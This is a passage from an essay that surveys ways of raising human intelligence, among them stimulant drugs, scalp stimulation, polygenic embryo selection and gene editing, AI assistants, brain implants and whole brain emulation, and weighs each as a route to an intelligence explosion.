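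The result seems to count against process overlap theory, in which working memory limits performance on nearly every test. But the players may have learned tricks that work only in the game, as the student did with his running times. If so, their working memory never grew, and the result is not a proper test of the theory.

### Stimulants and modafinil

Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil for sleep disorders. Some healthy students and employees take them to work better. Trials have found small benefits that depend on the task. *The impact of neuroscience on society* reports that amphetamine and methylphenidate improve learning mainly when people are tested some time after studying the material, which suggests that the drugs help make memories last. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a meta-analysis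 in which methylphenidate had some effect on memory but did not significantly improve attention or planning and self-control.

In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined trials in healthy adults and found average gains of 0.21 standard deviations for methylphenidate and 0.12 for modafinil, with no reliable gain for dextroamphetamine. On an IQ scale, those gains would be about three and two points. But the trials tested abilities such as recall and attention while the drug was active, so they do not show a lasting rise in intelligence.

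Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave people a harder kind of problem. From a list of items, each with a weight and a value, they had to choose the most valuable selection that would not exceed a knapsack's weight limit. An obvious method, starting with the items worth most per kilogram, can fail. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, one item weighs 6 kg and is worth $12, and two others weigh 5 kg and are worth $9 each. The first item is worth most per kilogram, but it leaves no room for either of the others. The best choice is the other two, worth $18 together. With 12 items there are 4,096 possible selections, so a person needs a systematic approach.

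Forty healthy adults took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo on four separate visits to a laboratory. Neither they nor the staff knew which capsule was which. At each visit they solved knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. On average they found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change how often they found it. But the items they chose on the drugs were worth slightly less than those they chose on the placebo.

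The drugs seem to have made people work harder but not better. On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones when given the placebo. They also moved about six more items in and out of the knapsack per problem, and about seven more on dextroamphetamine. Modafinil had no clear effect on either measure of effort. But on all three drugs, each move added less value on average. People's first full knapsack also shared fewer items with the best solution, which suggests they were choosing more randomly.

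People whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and those below average tended to rise above it. The experiment tested only one kind of puzzle and a single, fairly high dose of each drug, so it doesn't show what happens to someone who takes a small dose regularly or who has a boring task to finish. But it is some evidence against the idea that these drugs will make the best researchers better, since careful search through many possibilities is a large part of research.

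### Electrical stimulation through the scalp

Several methods pass a weak current through electrodes on the scalp to change how easily brain cells fire. The effects on healthy people have been inconsistent. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues reviewed studies of single sessions with a steady current and found no reliable effect on any of the mental abilities they examined.

The same year, Kristin Sellers and colleagues used a complete IQ test to measure the effect of a steady current. They tested 41 healthy adults, waited at least a week, and then tested them again after either real or sham stimulation. People normally do better the second time because of practice. The group that received real stimulation improved less than the sham group, so the current seems to have interfered with learning from the first test. Without the sham group, the researchers could have mistaken the remaining improvement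 for a benefit of stimulation.

Alternating current, which researchers can tune to the brain's own rhythms, has given better results. In 2022 Shrey Grover, Robert Reinhart and colleagues stimulated the brains of people aged 65 to 88 for 20 minutes on each of four days. Their memory for lists of words improved for at least a month, and those who started with poorer mental abilities benefited most. Stimulation may therefore help to reverse some of the decline that comes with age, but the study gives no reason to expect the same gain in a healthy 25-year-old.

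Younger people may also benefit mainly where they are weak. In 2025 a team including the neuroscientist Roi Cohen Kadosh reported on 72 young adults who practised arithmetic for five days while receiving either a randomly varying electrical current or a sham treatment. Stimulating the front of the brain helped people learn to calculate if the connections between the front and back of their brains were relatively weak. The study did not show that this gain spread to other skills.

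## Raising intelligence by choosing or editing genes

Training mostly improves performance on the task practised, but genes seem to affect many mental abilities together. If parents could give a child more of the genetic variants associated with high intelligence, they might raise *g* itself. Companies already sell a weak form of this to parents using in vitro fertilisation (IVF), by helping them choose among their embryos.

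### Heritability and polygenic scores

Nucleus Genomics, a company that ranks embryos, put up banners in the New York subway in 2025 that read "IQ is 50% genetic", according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). The 50% figure refers to heritability, the share of the differences in IQ between people in a population that is associated with differences in their genes. It doesn't mean that half of any one person's IQ comes from genes.

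Researchers usually estimate heritability from twins. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people. Suppose IQ scores correlate at 0.80 in identical pairs and 0.55 in fraternal pairs. Sharing the other half of that varying DNA adds 0.25 to the correlation, so sharing all of it would account for 0.50, which gives a heritability of 50%. The method assumes that identical twins don't have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins do. The result holds only for the population in the study. For example, food explains none of the differences in height where everyone is well fed, but starvation would still stunt anyone's growth.

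Twin studies don't show which genetic variants matter. To find out, researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people across millions of positions in the genome and estimate how strongly each variant is associated with higher or lower test scores. Nearly all the effects are tiny. A polygenic score multiplies each variant's estimated effect by the number of copies a person has (0, 1 or 2), then adds up the results.

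### Why scores predict less between siblings

Full siblings get all their variants from the same two parents, so the genetic variance among them is only half that in the population, which leaves parents less genetic variation to choose from.

The score also predicts differences between siblings less accurately than differences between families. If a variant happens to be more common in families with many books, its weight in the score includes some of the books' effect. This helps to predict differences between families, but not between siblings, who grow up with the same books. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* gives ancestry as another example, since a score can be accurate partly because it reflects where someone's ancestors lived, which is the same for all of a couple's embryos.

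Herasight, a competitor of Nucleus, tested its score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The score correlated with results on a reasoning test at 0.41 in the whole sample and 0.36 between siblings, so it predicted about 16% and 13% of the variance. The test has only 13 questions, so luck affects the results. Correcting for this raises the correlation between siblings to 0.46, or 21% of the variance. Nucleus reports about 19%, also after a correction.

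These figures seem to exceed a known ceiling. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, published in The Infinitesimal, the geneticist Sasha Gusev cites a large sibling study in which measured variants accounted for 14% of the variance in intelligence, the most that any score built from those variants could explain. Herasight's uncorrected 13% is below that ceiling, so most of the conflict probably comes from its correction for the test's unreliability. The correction is reasonable, because parents care about a child's ability and not about luck on a short test, but it depends on a good estimate of how unreliable the test is. Herasight also keeps part of its method secret, so outsiders cannot rebuild the score and check it.

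### What choosing the best of ten embryos gains

In IVF, a woman takes hormones so that many eggs ripen at once, and doctors collect the eggs and fertilise them. When the embryos have grown for a few days, the clinic removes five to ten cells from the part of each that will become the placenta. A laboratory reads the DNA, a company calculates the scores, and the parents can have the highest-scoring embryo implanted. On average, the gain over a randomly chosen embryo is roughly

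gain = expected best of *n* × accuracy × 7.5 IQ points

- The **expected best of *n*** is how far the highest of *n* embryos lies above their average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.
- **Accuracy** is the correlation between the score and the total effect of an embryo's genes on IQ. An accuracy of 1 means perfect knowledge of the genes, not of the child's future IQ.
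- **7.5 points** is the standard deviation of that genetic effect among siblings. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 and therefore a variance of 225. If heritability is 50%, genes account for 112.5 of this. Half of that, 56.25, lies between siblings, and its square root is 7.5.

With ten embryos and perfect accuracy, the gain is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 IQ points. With an accuracy of 0.4, it is 4.6 points. Most studies instead report the share of IQ variance that a score predicts. Dividing that share by the heritability and taking the square root gives the accuracy. With a heritability of 0.5, Nucleus's 19% corresponds to an accuracy of √(0.19/0.5), or 0.62.

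| | Share of IQ variance predicted | Accuracy | Gain, best of 5 | Gain, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 2019 | 4.3% | 0.29 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Gusev's ceiling | 14% | 0.53 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Nucleus, 2026 | 19% | 0.62 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Perfect knowledge of the genes | 50% | 1 | 8.7 | 11.5 |

Extra embryos help less and less. Going from ten to 1,000 only about doubles the gain.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, assumed perfect knowledge to get the figure of 11.5 points. Even so, they expected selection by itself to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated what parents could gain with the polygenic scores then available. They used the DNA of 919 young Greek men, paired the men at random as imaginary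 parents, and simulated ten embryos for each pair. Choosing the best of ten gained about 3 points, and choosing the best of five, a typical number for one round of IVF, gained about 2.5.

The two papers agree on the arithmetic but assume different levels of accuracy. Karavani and colleagues pointed out that the gain would double if scores predicted four times as much of the variance, and according to the companies' figures, they now do.

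### Checking the companies' claims

Herasight entered the market in 2025, promising 6 to 9 extra IQ points depending on the number of embryos. By the formula, selecting with its score would add 5 or 6 points with five embryos, and a gain of 9 would take about 20 embryos. In September 2026 the founder of Nucleus, Kian Sadeghi, said that its new model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". The company's technical paper shows that this is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. The expected gain over an embryo chosen without the score is half as large, about 7 points, which matches the formula.

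So the headline is misleading, but a gain of 5 to 7 points is believable. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis from 2016–17, put the ceiling at 9 points for the best of ten embryos, using a higher estimate than Gusev's of how much measured variants can explain. However, the evidence comes from adult siblings of European ancestry. In Herasight's tests on American children, the score kept only 66% of its effect in African Americans and 59% in East Asian Americans. Nobody has yet tested whether selected children show a gain as adults, because a company first announced the birth of a child chosen by polygenic score in 2021.

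The average gain is also a poor guide to how one child will turn out. Karavani and colleagues worked through a favourable case in which parents of average intelligence choose from ten embryos using a score that predicts 15% of the variance in IQ. The child's expected IQ is 106, with a 95% chance of falling between 88 and 125 and about a one in four chance of falling below 100. They also looked at 28 large families whose children had grown up. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them, although that score predicted about 25% of the variance in height.

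This supports the American advertising watchdog that told Nucleus to stop implying it can accurately identify which embryo will be the smartest. Freedom Bunker reports that Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening.

Gusev adds that a person's scores on two IQ tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average, more than the gain from selection. But chance raises a score as often as it lowers it, while selection moves the average in one direction. Small shifts in an average can have large effects at the extremes. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* quotes Steve Hsu, a physicist who co-founded the screening company Genomic Prediction, on a child with "three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT". If IQ alone decided admission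 and the threshold were 133, a gain of 7 points would triple the chance, from about 1.4% to 4.2%.

### Many generations in a dish

Choosing once can only pick from what two parents happen to produce. Iterated embryo selection would repeat the process in the laboratory, without waiting for anyone to grow up:

1. Choose the embryos with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn the cells into eggs and sperm.
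3. Combine eggs and sperm from different embryos to make new embryos.
4. Repeat, and finally implant one of the results.

Shulman described the idea in 2009. Shulman and Bostrom later estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos could raise IQ by up to 65 points, and ten rounds by up to 130. These are upper limits because they assume that the genetic scores are accurate and stay accurate. Real scores mostly use markers that people inherit together with the variants that affect intelligence. Each round of reproduction shuffles the DNA and separates some markers from those variants, so the scores would become less accurate with each round.

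The missing technology is the second step, growing eggs or sperm from stem cells. Scientists have bred mice from eggs grown this way, but no clinic can do it with human cells. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first human birth from such eggs or sperm. Even then, doctors would have to show that cells stay healthy through many rounds in a dish, and the first evidence about intelligence would come years later.

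The same technology could supply many more embryos to choose from, which is why Herasight treats it as a priority, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. With Nucleus's accuracy, choosing the best of 100 embryos would add about 12 points, and choosing the best of 1,000 would add about 15.

### Editing many variants at once

Editing could give a child variants that neither parent has. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, published in *Nature*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated how it might affect disease risk. They assumed that the variants linked to each disease cause it, and modelled changing the ten most important ones. The lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease fell from 5% to under 0.6%, and the risk of type 2 diabetes fell from 10% to 0.2%. They did not model intelligence, but they consider large changes in it conceivable.

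Raising intelligence would take many more edits, because no known common variants have such large effects on it. Visscher and colleagues estimate that each copy of a typical variant changes a trait by less than about 1% of a standard deviation, or 0.15 IQ points. If half of all copies in the population are already the version that raises IQ, an average embryo has one copy left to correct at each place. Correcting 100 places would then add at most about 15 points.

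Nobody can safely make that many edits in an embryo. Editing tools sometimes cut in the wrong place, and the risk grows with each edit. Visscher and colleagues think it may become possible to edit tens or hundreds of variants in about 30 years.

To edit genes, researchers would also have to know which variants are causes. A marker that sits next to the real cause works well for choosing embryos, since an embryo usually inherits both, but editing only the marker does nothing useful and may do harm. In the model, if the two most important of ten variants for heart disease turn out not to be causes, the risk falls about tenfold instead of 32-fold.

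In a commentary in *Nature*, Shai Carmi (a senior author of the 2019 study on embryos), the lawyer Henry Greely and the geneticist Kevin Mitchell called editing embryos to prevent disease unsafe and unproven. Visscher's group acknowledges most of the technical obstacles, so the dispute is largely over whether calculations that assume these obstacles are solved are useful for predicting the future.

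### Side effects and the limits of extrapolation

Many genetic variants affect several traits. Carmi Lab warns that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ comes with higher risks of anorexia and autism. Scott Alexander, who declares a conflict of interest, replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* that parents whose child gets into Harvard don't worry that the child's talent slightly raises the risk of anorexia. Selection only picks from children the parents could have had anyway. This is a good reply for a gain of 7 points, but it doesn't cover genomes unlike any that have existed.

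The most optimistic predictions concern genomes with far more intelligence-raising variants than people normally have. Suppose that 10,000 places in the genome affect intelligence, that each person has two copies of each, and that a coin toss decides each copy, with heads giving the better version. The average person gets 10,000 heads out of 20,000. The standard deviation is only about 71, so almost nobody gets more than 10,300. A genome with all heads would be 141 standard deviations above average. In a 2014 essay, Hsu estimated the potential improvement at about 100 standard deviations, or more than 1,000 IQ points.

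IQ ranks people against each other, so a score of 1,000 has no meaning. The calculation also assumes that effects measured in ordinary people keep adding up far outside the observed range. An increase of 100 standard deviations in height would produce a man almost eight metres tall.

More modest extrapolations have worked in animals. Breeders have produced chickens that weigh more than four times as much as chickens of the same age did in the 1950s, though the birds are prone to leg and heart problems. Large gains in intelligence may also be possible, but the chickens' health problems are a reason to expect side effects.

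### Why evolution has not already done it

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and the philosopher Anders Sandberg propose a test for any enhancement. If it would be such an improvement, why haven't people already evolved it? An easy change that made people cleverer at no cost should have spread long ago, so there may be a hidden cost. They allow three kinds of exception:

- **Changed trade-offs.** The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, which was a serious cost when food was scarce. A larger head made birth more dangerous before Caesarean sections.
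- **Different values.** Evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants. People may want to understand physics even if that leaves them with fewer children.
- **Limits of evolution.** Selection works slowly, cannot plan ahead, and may get stuck where every small change makes things worse.

Harmful mutations are an example of the last exception. New ones appear in every generation, and selection is slow to remove those that do very little damage. Replacing them with the usual version might raise intelligence without any trade-off. Changing common variants is more likely to involve a trade-off, because they may have become common by being useful in some other way. Visscher and colleagues also modelled a trait for which middling values are best for survival and reproduction, and found that large edits could then do considerable harm.

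The argument is therefore a much stronger objection to editing hundreds of common variants than to choosing among a couple's embryos, because natural reproduction could have produced any of those embryos.

### Inequality and law

One customer paid Nucleus about $10,000 to screen her embryos, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. IVF itself costs about $15,000 in the United States. Alexander expects the price of the genetic analysis to keep falling, but notes that IVF has hardly become cheaper in 25 years. Visscher and colleagues calculated that editing genomes to reduce disease risk would increase inequality at first and reduce it only once more than half the population had edited genomes.

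Embryo screening for intelligence is legal in the United States, but Britain allows screening only to prevent serious disease, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies*. Editing embryos for reproduction faces much stronger opposition. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui went to prison after announcing in 2018 that gene-edited twins had been born. But in one international survey, 64% of respondents in India approved of editing embryos for intelligence, a far higher share than in any other country surveyed. Visscher and colleagues warn that countries may feel pressure to allow such uses for fear of falling behind.

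### Twenty-five years per round

An intelligence explosion would require enhanced people to find better methods of enhancement. A child born today will start research in about 25 years, around 2051. If each generation then gained 7 points, four generations would gain 28 points in a century. This growth would be linear, and would speed up only if the enhanced researchers improved the methods.

Ordinary researchers are improving genetic selection without help from enhanced people. The share of variance that polygenic scores predict roughly quadrupled between 2019 and 2026. By the time today's selected children have doctorates, the methods their parents used will be long out of date.

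The first generation would also be small. In the United States, 2–3% of babies are born through IVF. If selection raised the scores of all these children by 7 points, the national average for that year's births would rise by about 0.2 points. The effect at the top would be larger. About four times as many of the selected children would score above 145 as without selection, which would raise the number of such children nationwide by roughly 10%. That might noticeably help science in the 2050s and 2060s, but it would not amount to an intelligence explosion.

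Iterated selection could fit several generations into a few years, but the resulting child would still need 25 years to become a researcher. If editing hundreds of variants becomes possible in the mid-2050s, the first edited researchers would start work around 2080. New AI models appear every few months, so this loop has a far longer generation time than AI development.

Some people who fear superintelligent AI want to enhance human intelligence before anyone builds it. Yudkowsky has argued for halting the development of such AI and making people intelligent enough to work out how to build it safely. If this were done by genetically enhancing embryos, the halt would have to last at least 25 years, and probably much longer for large gains.

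Editing the genes of adults would avoid the wait. But the editing tools would have to reach billions of brain cells, and variants that act while the brain is growing might do nothing in an adult. Visscher and colleagues say it is unknown whether such treatments will ever work for traits that depend on very many genes, especially in tissue as hard to reach as the brain.

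## Raising intelligence with tools, implants and brain emulation

An adult can start using a tool today, without the 25-year wait for an enhanced child to grow up. Engineers proposed using computers to raise intelligence decades before Vinge made it one of his routes to the singularity.

### What the pioneers wanted to amplify

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote in 1956 that machines could amplify intelligence as they already amplified physical power. He thought intellectual power might be the same thing as "power of appropriate selection", since nearly every puzzle amounts to picking the right item from a set. If a person narrows 1,024 possible answers to 32 and a machine then finds the right one, each has halved the options five times. Counted this way, which is much like Yudkowsky's later measure of optimisation power, the result is the joint work of the person and the machine.

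J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, wanted to increase the time available for thought. For his 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, he tracked his working hours and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, on tasks such as finding data and plotting graphs. A computer that did all this instantly would have given him almost seven times as much time for real thought, but would not have improved the thinking itself. Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary, because he believed machines would eventually think well enough alone.

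Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse, wanted to make people better able to approach complex problems. His 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* treats a trained person, together with language, tools and methods, as the system to improve. He also thought better tools would help people design still better ones, which is the same loop as in Good's argument except that a person remains part of it.

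### Whether a tool can be part of a mind

In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a tool can be part of a person's mind. In their example, Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook, looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They count the notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and accepted each entry when he wrote it.

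Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that a thing can affect a mind without being part of it. On their view, Otto's notebook makes up for his poor memory but is not part of it. By the same reasoning, a calculator helps a person get answers without making them better at arithmetic. In Jebari and Lundborg's terms, the calculator raises the person's techne but not their intelligence.

AI assistants don't fit Clark and Chalmers's conditions well. Otto's notebook contains only what he has already accepted, whereas an assistant produces answers its user has never seen. A user could still trust those answers automatically, but would then accept the wrong ones too.

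For the singularity argument, whether a tool counts as part of the mind matters less than whether a person can do more with it. If a person working with an AI does no better than the AI alone, the person contributes nothing. If the person later works without the AI and does no better than before using it, the AI has not raised that person's own ability.

### Whether people add anything to AI

Comparisons of human-AI combinations with AI alone usually start from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

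Whether people and AI did better together depended on which was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they were right 69% of the time. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. People who are good at a task seem to be better at judging when to trust the AI.

A person can make a good system worse. Suppose an AI gets 90 cases out of 100 right. Its user corrects half of its ten mistakes but also overrules one in ten of its correct answers. The pair gains five cases and loses nine, so they get 86 right.

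Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI together created something, such as a text or an image, than when they made a decision. But only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creative work, and most of the AI systems were much weaker than current ones.

Trials with language models show a similar pattern. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues had 50 doctors diagnose difficult cases using the usual reference works, and gave some of them, chosen at random, GPT-4 as well. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 by itself scored about 92%. In a later trial, 92 doctors decided how to treat patients, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, but no better than GPT-4 alone.

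In a 2025 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 776 Procter & Gamble employees developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with the work of individuals without AI, the work of pairs without AI was 0.24 standard deviations better, and that of individuals with AI was 0.37 standard deviations better. One person with AI therefore did at least as well as two people without it. The experiment did not include AI working alone, so it can't show how much the people contributed.

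When people work with computers, the human contribution may not last, judging from chess. In 2005, two amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs were better at deciding which program to trust in each position. Today's programs are so strong that a human partner can add very little.

### What people can do once the assistant is gone

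Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey practise mathematics with or without GPT-4. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than pupils without AI, but scored 17% lower on an exam where no one could use it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127%, and pupils who used it did about as well on the exam as those who had practised without AI.

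Adults can also learn less when they use AI. In an experiment that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published in January 2026, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%, a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group was not significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant for explanations learned more than those who just had it write the code.

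Established skills may also weaken, though the evidence is thinner. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomized, so differences between the patients in the two periods could explain part of the fall.

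AI assistants can also teach well. Greg Kestin and colleagues had 194 physics students at Harvard learn one topic from a carefully designed AI tutor and another in a well-run class. The students learned much more from the tutor, by at least 0.7 standard deviations. Like schooling, this tutoring improves what people can do unaided, but the test covered the lesson they had just had. These four studies show changes in particular skills. None of them measured general ability, so they provide little evidence about whether AI makes people more or less intelligent.

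### What brain implants do now

An implant might extend a mind better than a separate device, because the user always has it. Most of the implants that have drawn attention read signals from the brain. When a paralysed person tries to move a hand or speak, electrodes record activity in the part of the brain that controls the movement, and software works out what the person was trying to do.

In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported on a man who had almost lost the ability to speak because of the nerve disease ALS. Their system used 256 electrodes to turn his attempted speech into text at about 32 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. It had a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got 97.5% of the words right over more than eight months. In 2025 the same group showed that the system could produce a voice directly, with a delay of about a fortieth of a second. Listeners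 understood nearly 60% of the words, compared with 4% of his unaided speech.

Engineers often compare implants in bits per second. Picking the right square from a grid of 1,024 conveys 10 bits, so someone who does this every 1.25 seconds communicates at 8 bits per second. That was the record for cursor control that the company Neuralink reported for its first patient in 2024. It is a remarkable result for someone who can't move his hands, but the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that healthy people manage only about 10 bits per second in tasks such as typing or playing video games. A faster connection would therefore not necessarily help healthy people much, because their hands may not be what limits them.

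Restoring speech is also not evidence that an implant improves reasoning. The man with ALS already knew what he wanted to say, and the implant let him say it again. The implant only removes a deficit, as the diet for phenylketonuria does.

Experimental memory implants come closer to enhancement because they change what the brain does. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues used electrodes to record the activity of the hippocampus, a region essential for new memories, in eight people with epilepsy. They worked out which patterns went with successful recall and played each person's own patterns back through the electrodes. Short-term recall of images improved by about 37%. The same year Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues stimulated another region in 25 patients whenever a computer predicted that they would forget a word, and recall rose by 15%.

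The timing and location of stimulation seem to matter a great deal, since Joshua Jacobs and colleagues found in 2016 that stimulating the hippocampus and the area next to it made memory worse in 49 patients. All these people had electrodes in their brains because of severe epilepsy, which often damages memory. To show that an implant raises intelligence, researchers would have to put one in healthy people, compare real with sham stimulation, and find gains on reasoning tasks the participants had not practised. Nobody has done this, and the risk of brain surgery is a good reason not to.

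### What it takes to emulate a brain

Whole brain emulation would not need living tissue. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish it from simulation. A language model trained on someone's diary might simulate that person by imitating their opinions and style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation reproduces the brain's internal processes, so it would retrieve the actual memory or fail to find one.

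The work has several stages:

1. **Recording.** Researchers measure the activity of neurons in living animals, to learn how the cells behave.
2. **Scanning.** They preserve a brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each one with an electron microscope.
3. **Reconstruction.** Software traces every neuron through thousands of images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a complete wiring diagram.
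4. **Modelling.** Researchers give each neuron an equation and each connection a strength.
5. **Running.** A computer calculates the activity from moment to moment, ideally while controlling a real or virtual body.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstruction has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Modelling is harder, because a wiring diagram does not show how strong a connection is, how it changes with learning, or how the brain's chemical signals affect it. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with enough detail to see each one fire, so modellers mostly have to guess the missing values.

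### The worm, the fly and the mouse

| | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Most complete model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete since 1986 | Reproduces some simple behaviours in a virtual body |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Covers the whole brain with very simple neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons | Covers the cortex, with nearly 10 million detailed neurons |

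The worm *C. elegans* is the clearest example of how little can be learned from a brain map alone. Forty years after the worm's map was published, The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) still proposed using the worm for "a first actual attempt" to build a working brain up from its molecules.

A model of the fly brain, built in 2024 by Philip Shiu and colleagues, has had more publicity. Each neuron in the model adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, fires at a threshold and resets. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that only the layout and number of contacts come from the map of the brain's connections. Every neuron has the same threshold because nobody can measure them all. Even so, when the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread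 to the neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. They tested the model's predictions on live flies, and some held up.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body that walked, groomed itself and ate, and its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more limited achievement. Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads the activity of a few neurons that send commands to the body, and separate software trained to imitate a fly's walk moves the legs. The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and the system largely lacks learning, hunger and hormones.

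Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that a short script with rules such as "if dust, groom; if sugar, feed" would produce much the same video. This criticism is right about the video but not about Shiu's model, which made testable predictions. A better demonstration would also need to include the fly's nerve cord, where thousands of neurons turn commands into steps. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* now provides a finished map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord.

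Scientists have the computing power to simulate a mouse's cortex but don't yet understand its biology well enough to do so accurately. GeekWire (2025) describes a simulation of the whole cortex, with 26 billion connections, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The computer took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The simulation can't rewire its connections, so it can't learn as a mouse does. Anton Arkhipov, one of its makers, stressed that being able to run such a model does not make it accurate.

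Mapping a real mouse brain would be the next step. A 2023 estimate put the cost of correcting tracing errors alone at $7–21 billion, but Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that new methods could map the whole brain in about five years for $100 million, or $1.43 per neuron, a seventieth of the per-neuron cost for a zebrafish. Eon hopes to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That looks very optimistic, since nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates three to eight years for full emulations of a fly and a zebrafish, and a few decades for a human.

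### Faster, more numerous or better

Suppose somebody emulates a human physicist. Running the emulation 100 times as fast as a brain would fit a year of thought into less than four days, but the physicist could have had the same thoughts in a year. Making 100 copies would add 100 trained researchers, who would all tend to miss the same things. Improving the emulation would mean changing it so that it understood things the physicist never could.

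Only the last of these raises intelligence in Chalmers's sense, and he doubts that emulation alone leads there, because making a copy more faithful does not make it more intelligent. Researchers would also need to know what to change, and a copy can work perfectly even if no one understands it. For example, researchers have had a complete map of the fly's brain for two years, but still do not know how to make a fly more intelligent.

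The opposing argument is that an emulation would be much easier to improve than a brain, because researchers could copy it, alter one copy, test it the same afternoon and go back to the original if the change did harm. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that an uploaded person would become extremely powerful through "fast, self-modified cognition". Robin Hanson argued in *The Age of Em* (2016) that emulations would transform the economy even if they were no cleverer than people, because they would be fast and cheap to copy.

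Chalmers accepts much of this. He thinks fast emulations, or large groups of them, could speed up the search for a better method, and that researchers might modify them significantly. He claims only that the extra intelligence would come from that other method. This seems right, but it gives little reassurance to anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, since emulated researchers could be the ones who find the method. Modifying emulations would also raise a serious moral problem. As Chalmers argued in *Mind Uploading* (2014), a good enough emulation would probably be conscious, so each failed modification might harm a person.

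Chalmers expects even less from enhancement that keeps a biological brain at the centre. He calls it "at best a first stage" of an intelligence explosion because the brain's speed and architecture are limited. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip goes through billions of cycles. To keep up with machines, people would probably have to replace their brains bit by bit with artificial parts, or scan them and run the result on a computer. Current scanning methods destroy the brain, and Chalmers would hesitate to try this because he is unsure whether the copy would be the same person.

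A slow brain could still direct fast machines, as a director can run a company whose staff together do far more thinking than any one person, as long as the director doesn't have to check every step. But the growth would then be in the machines, as Chalmers predicts. The trials with doctors suggest that a person who does check every step can already make the combination worse than the machine alone.

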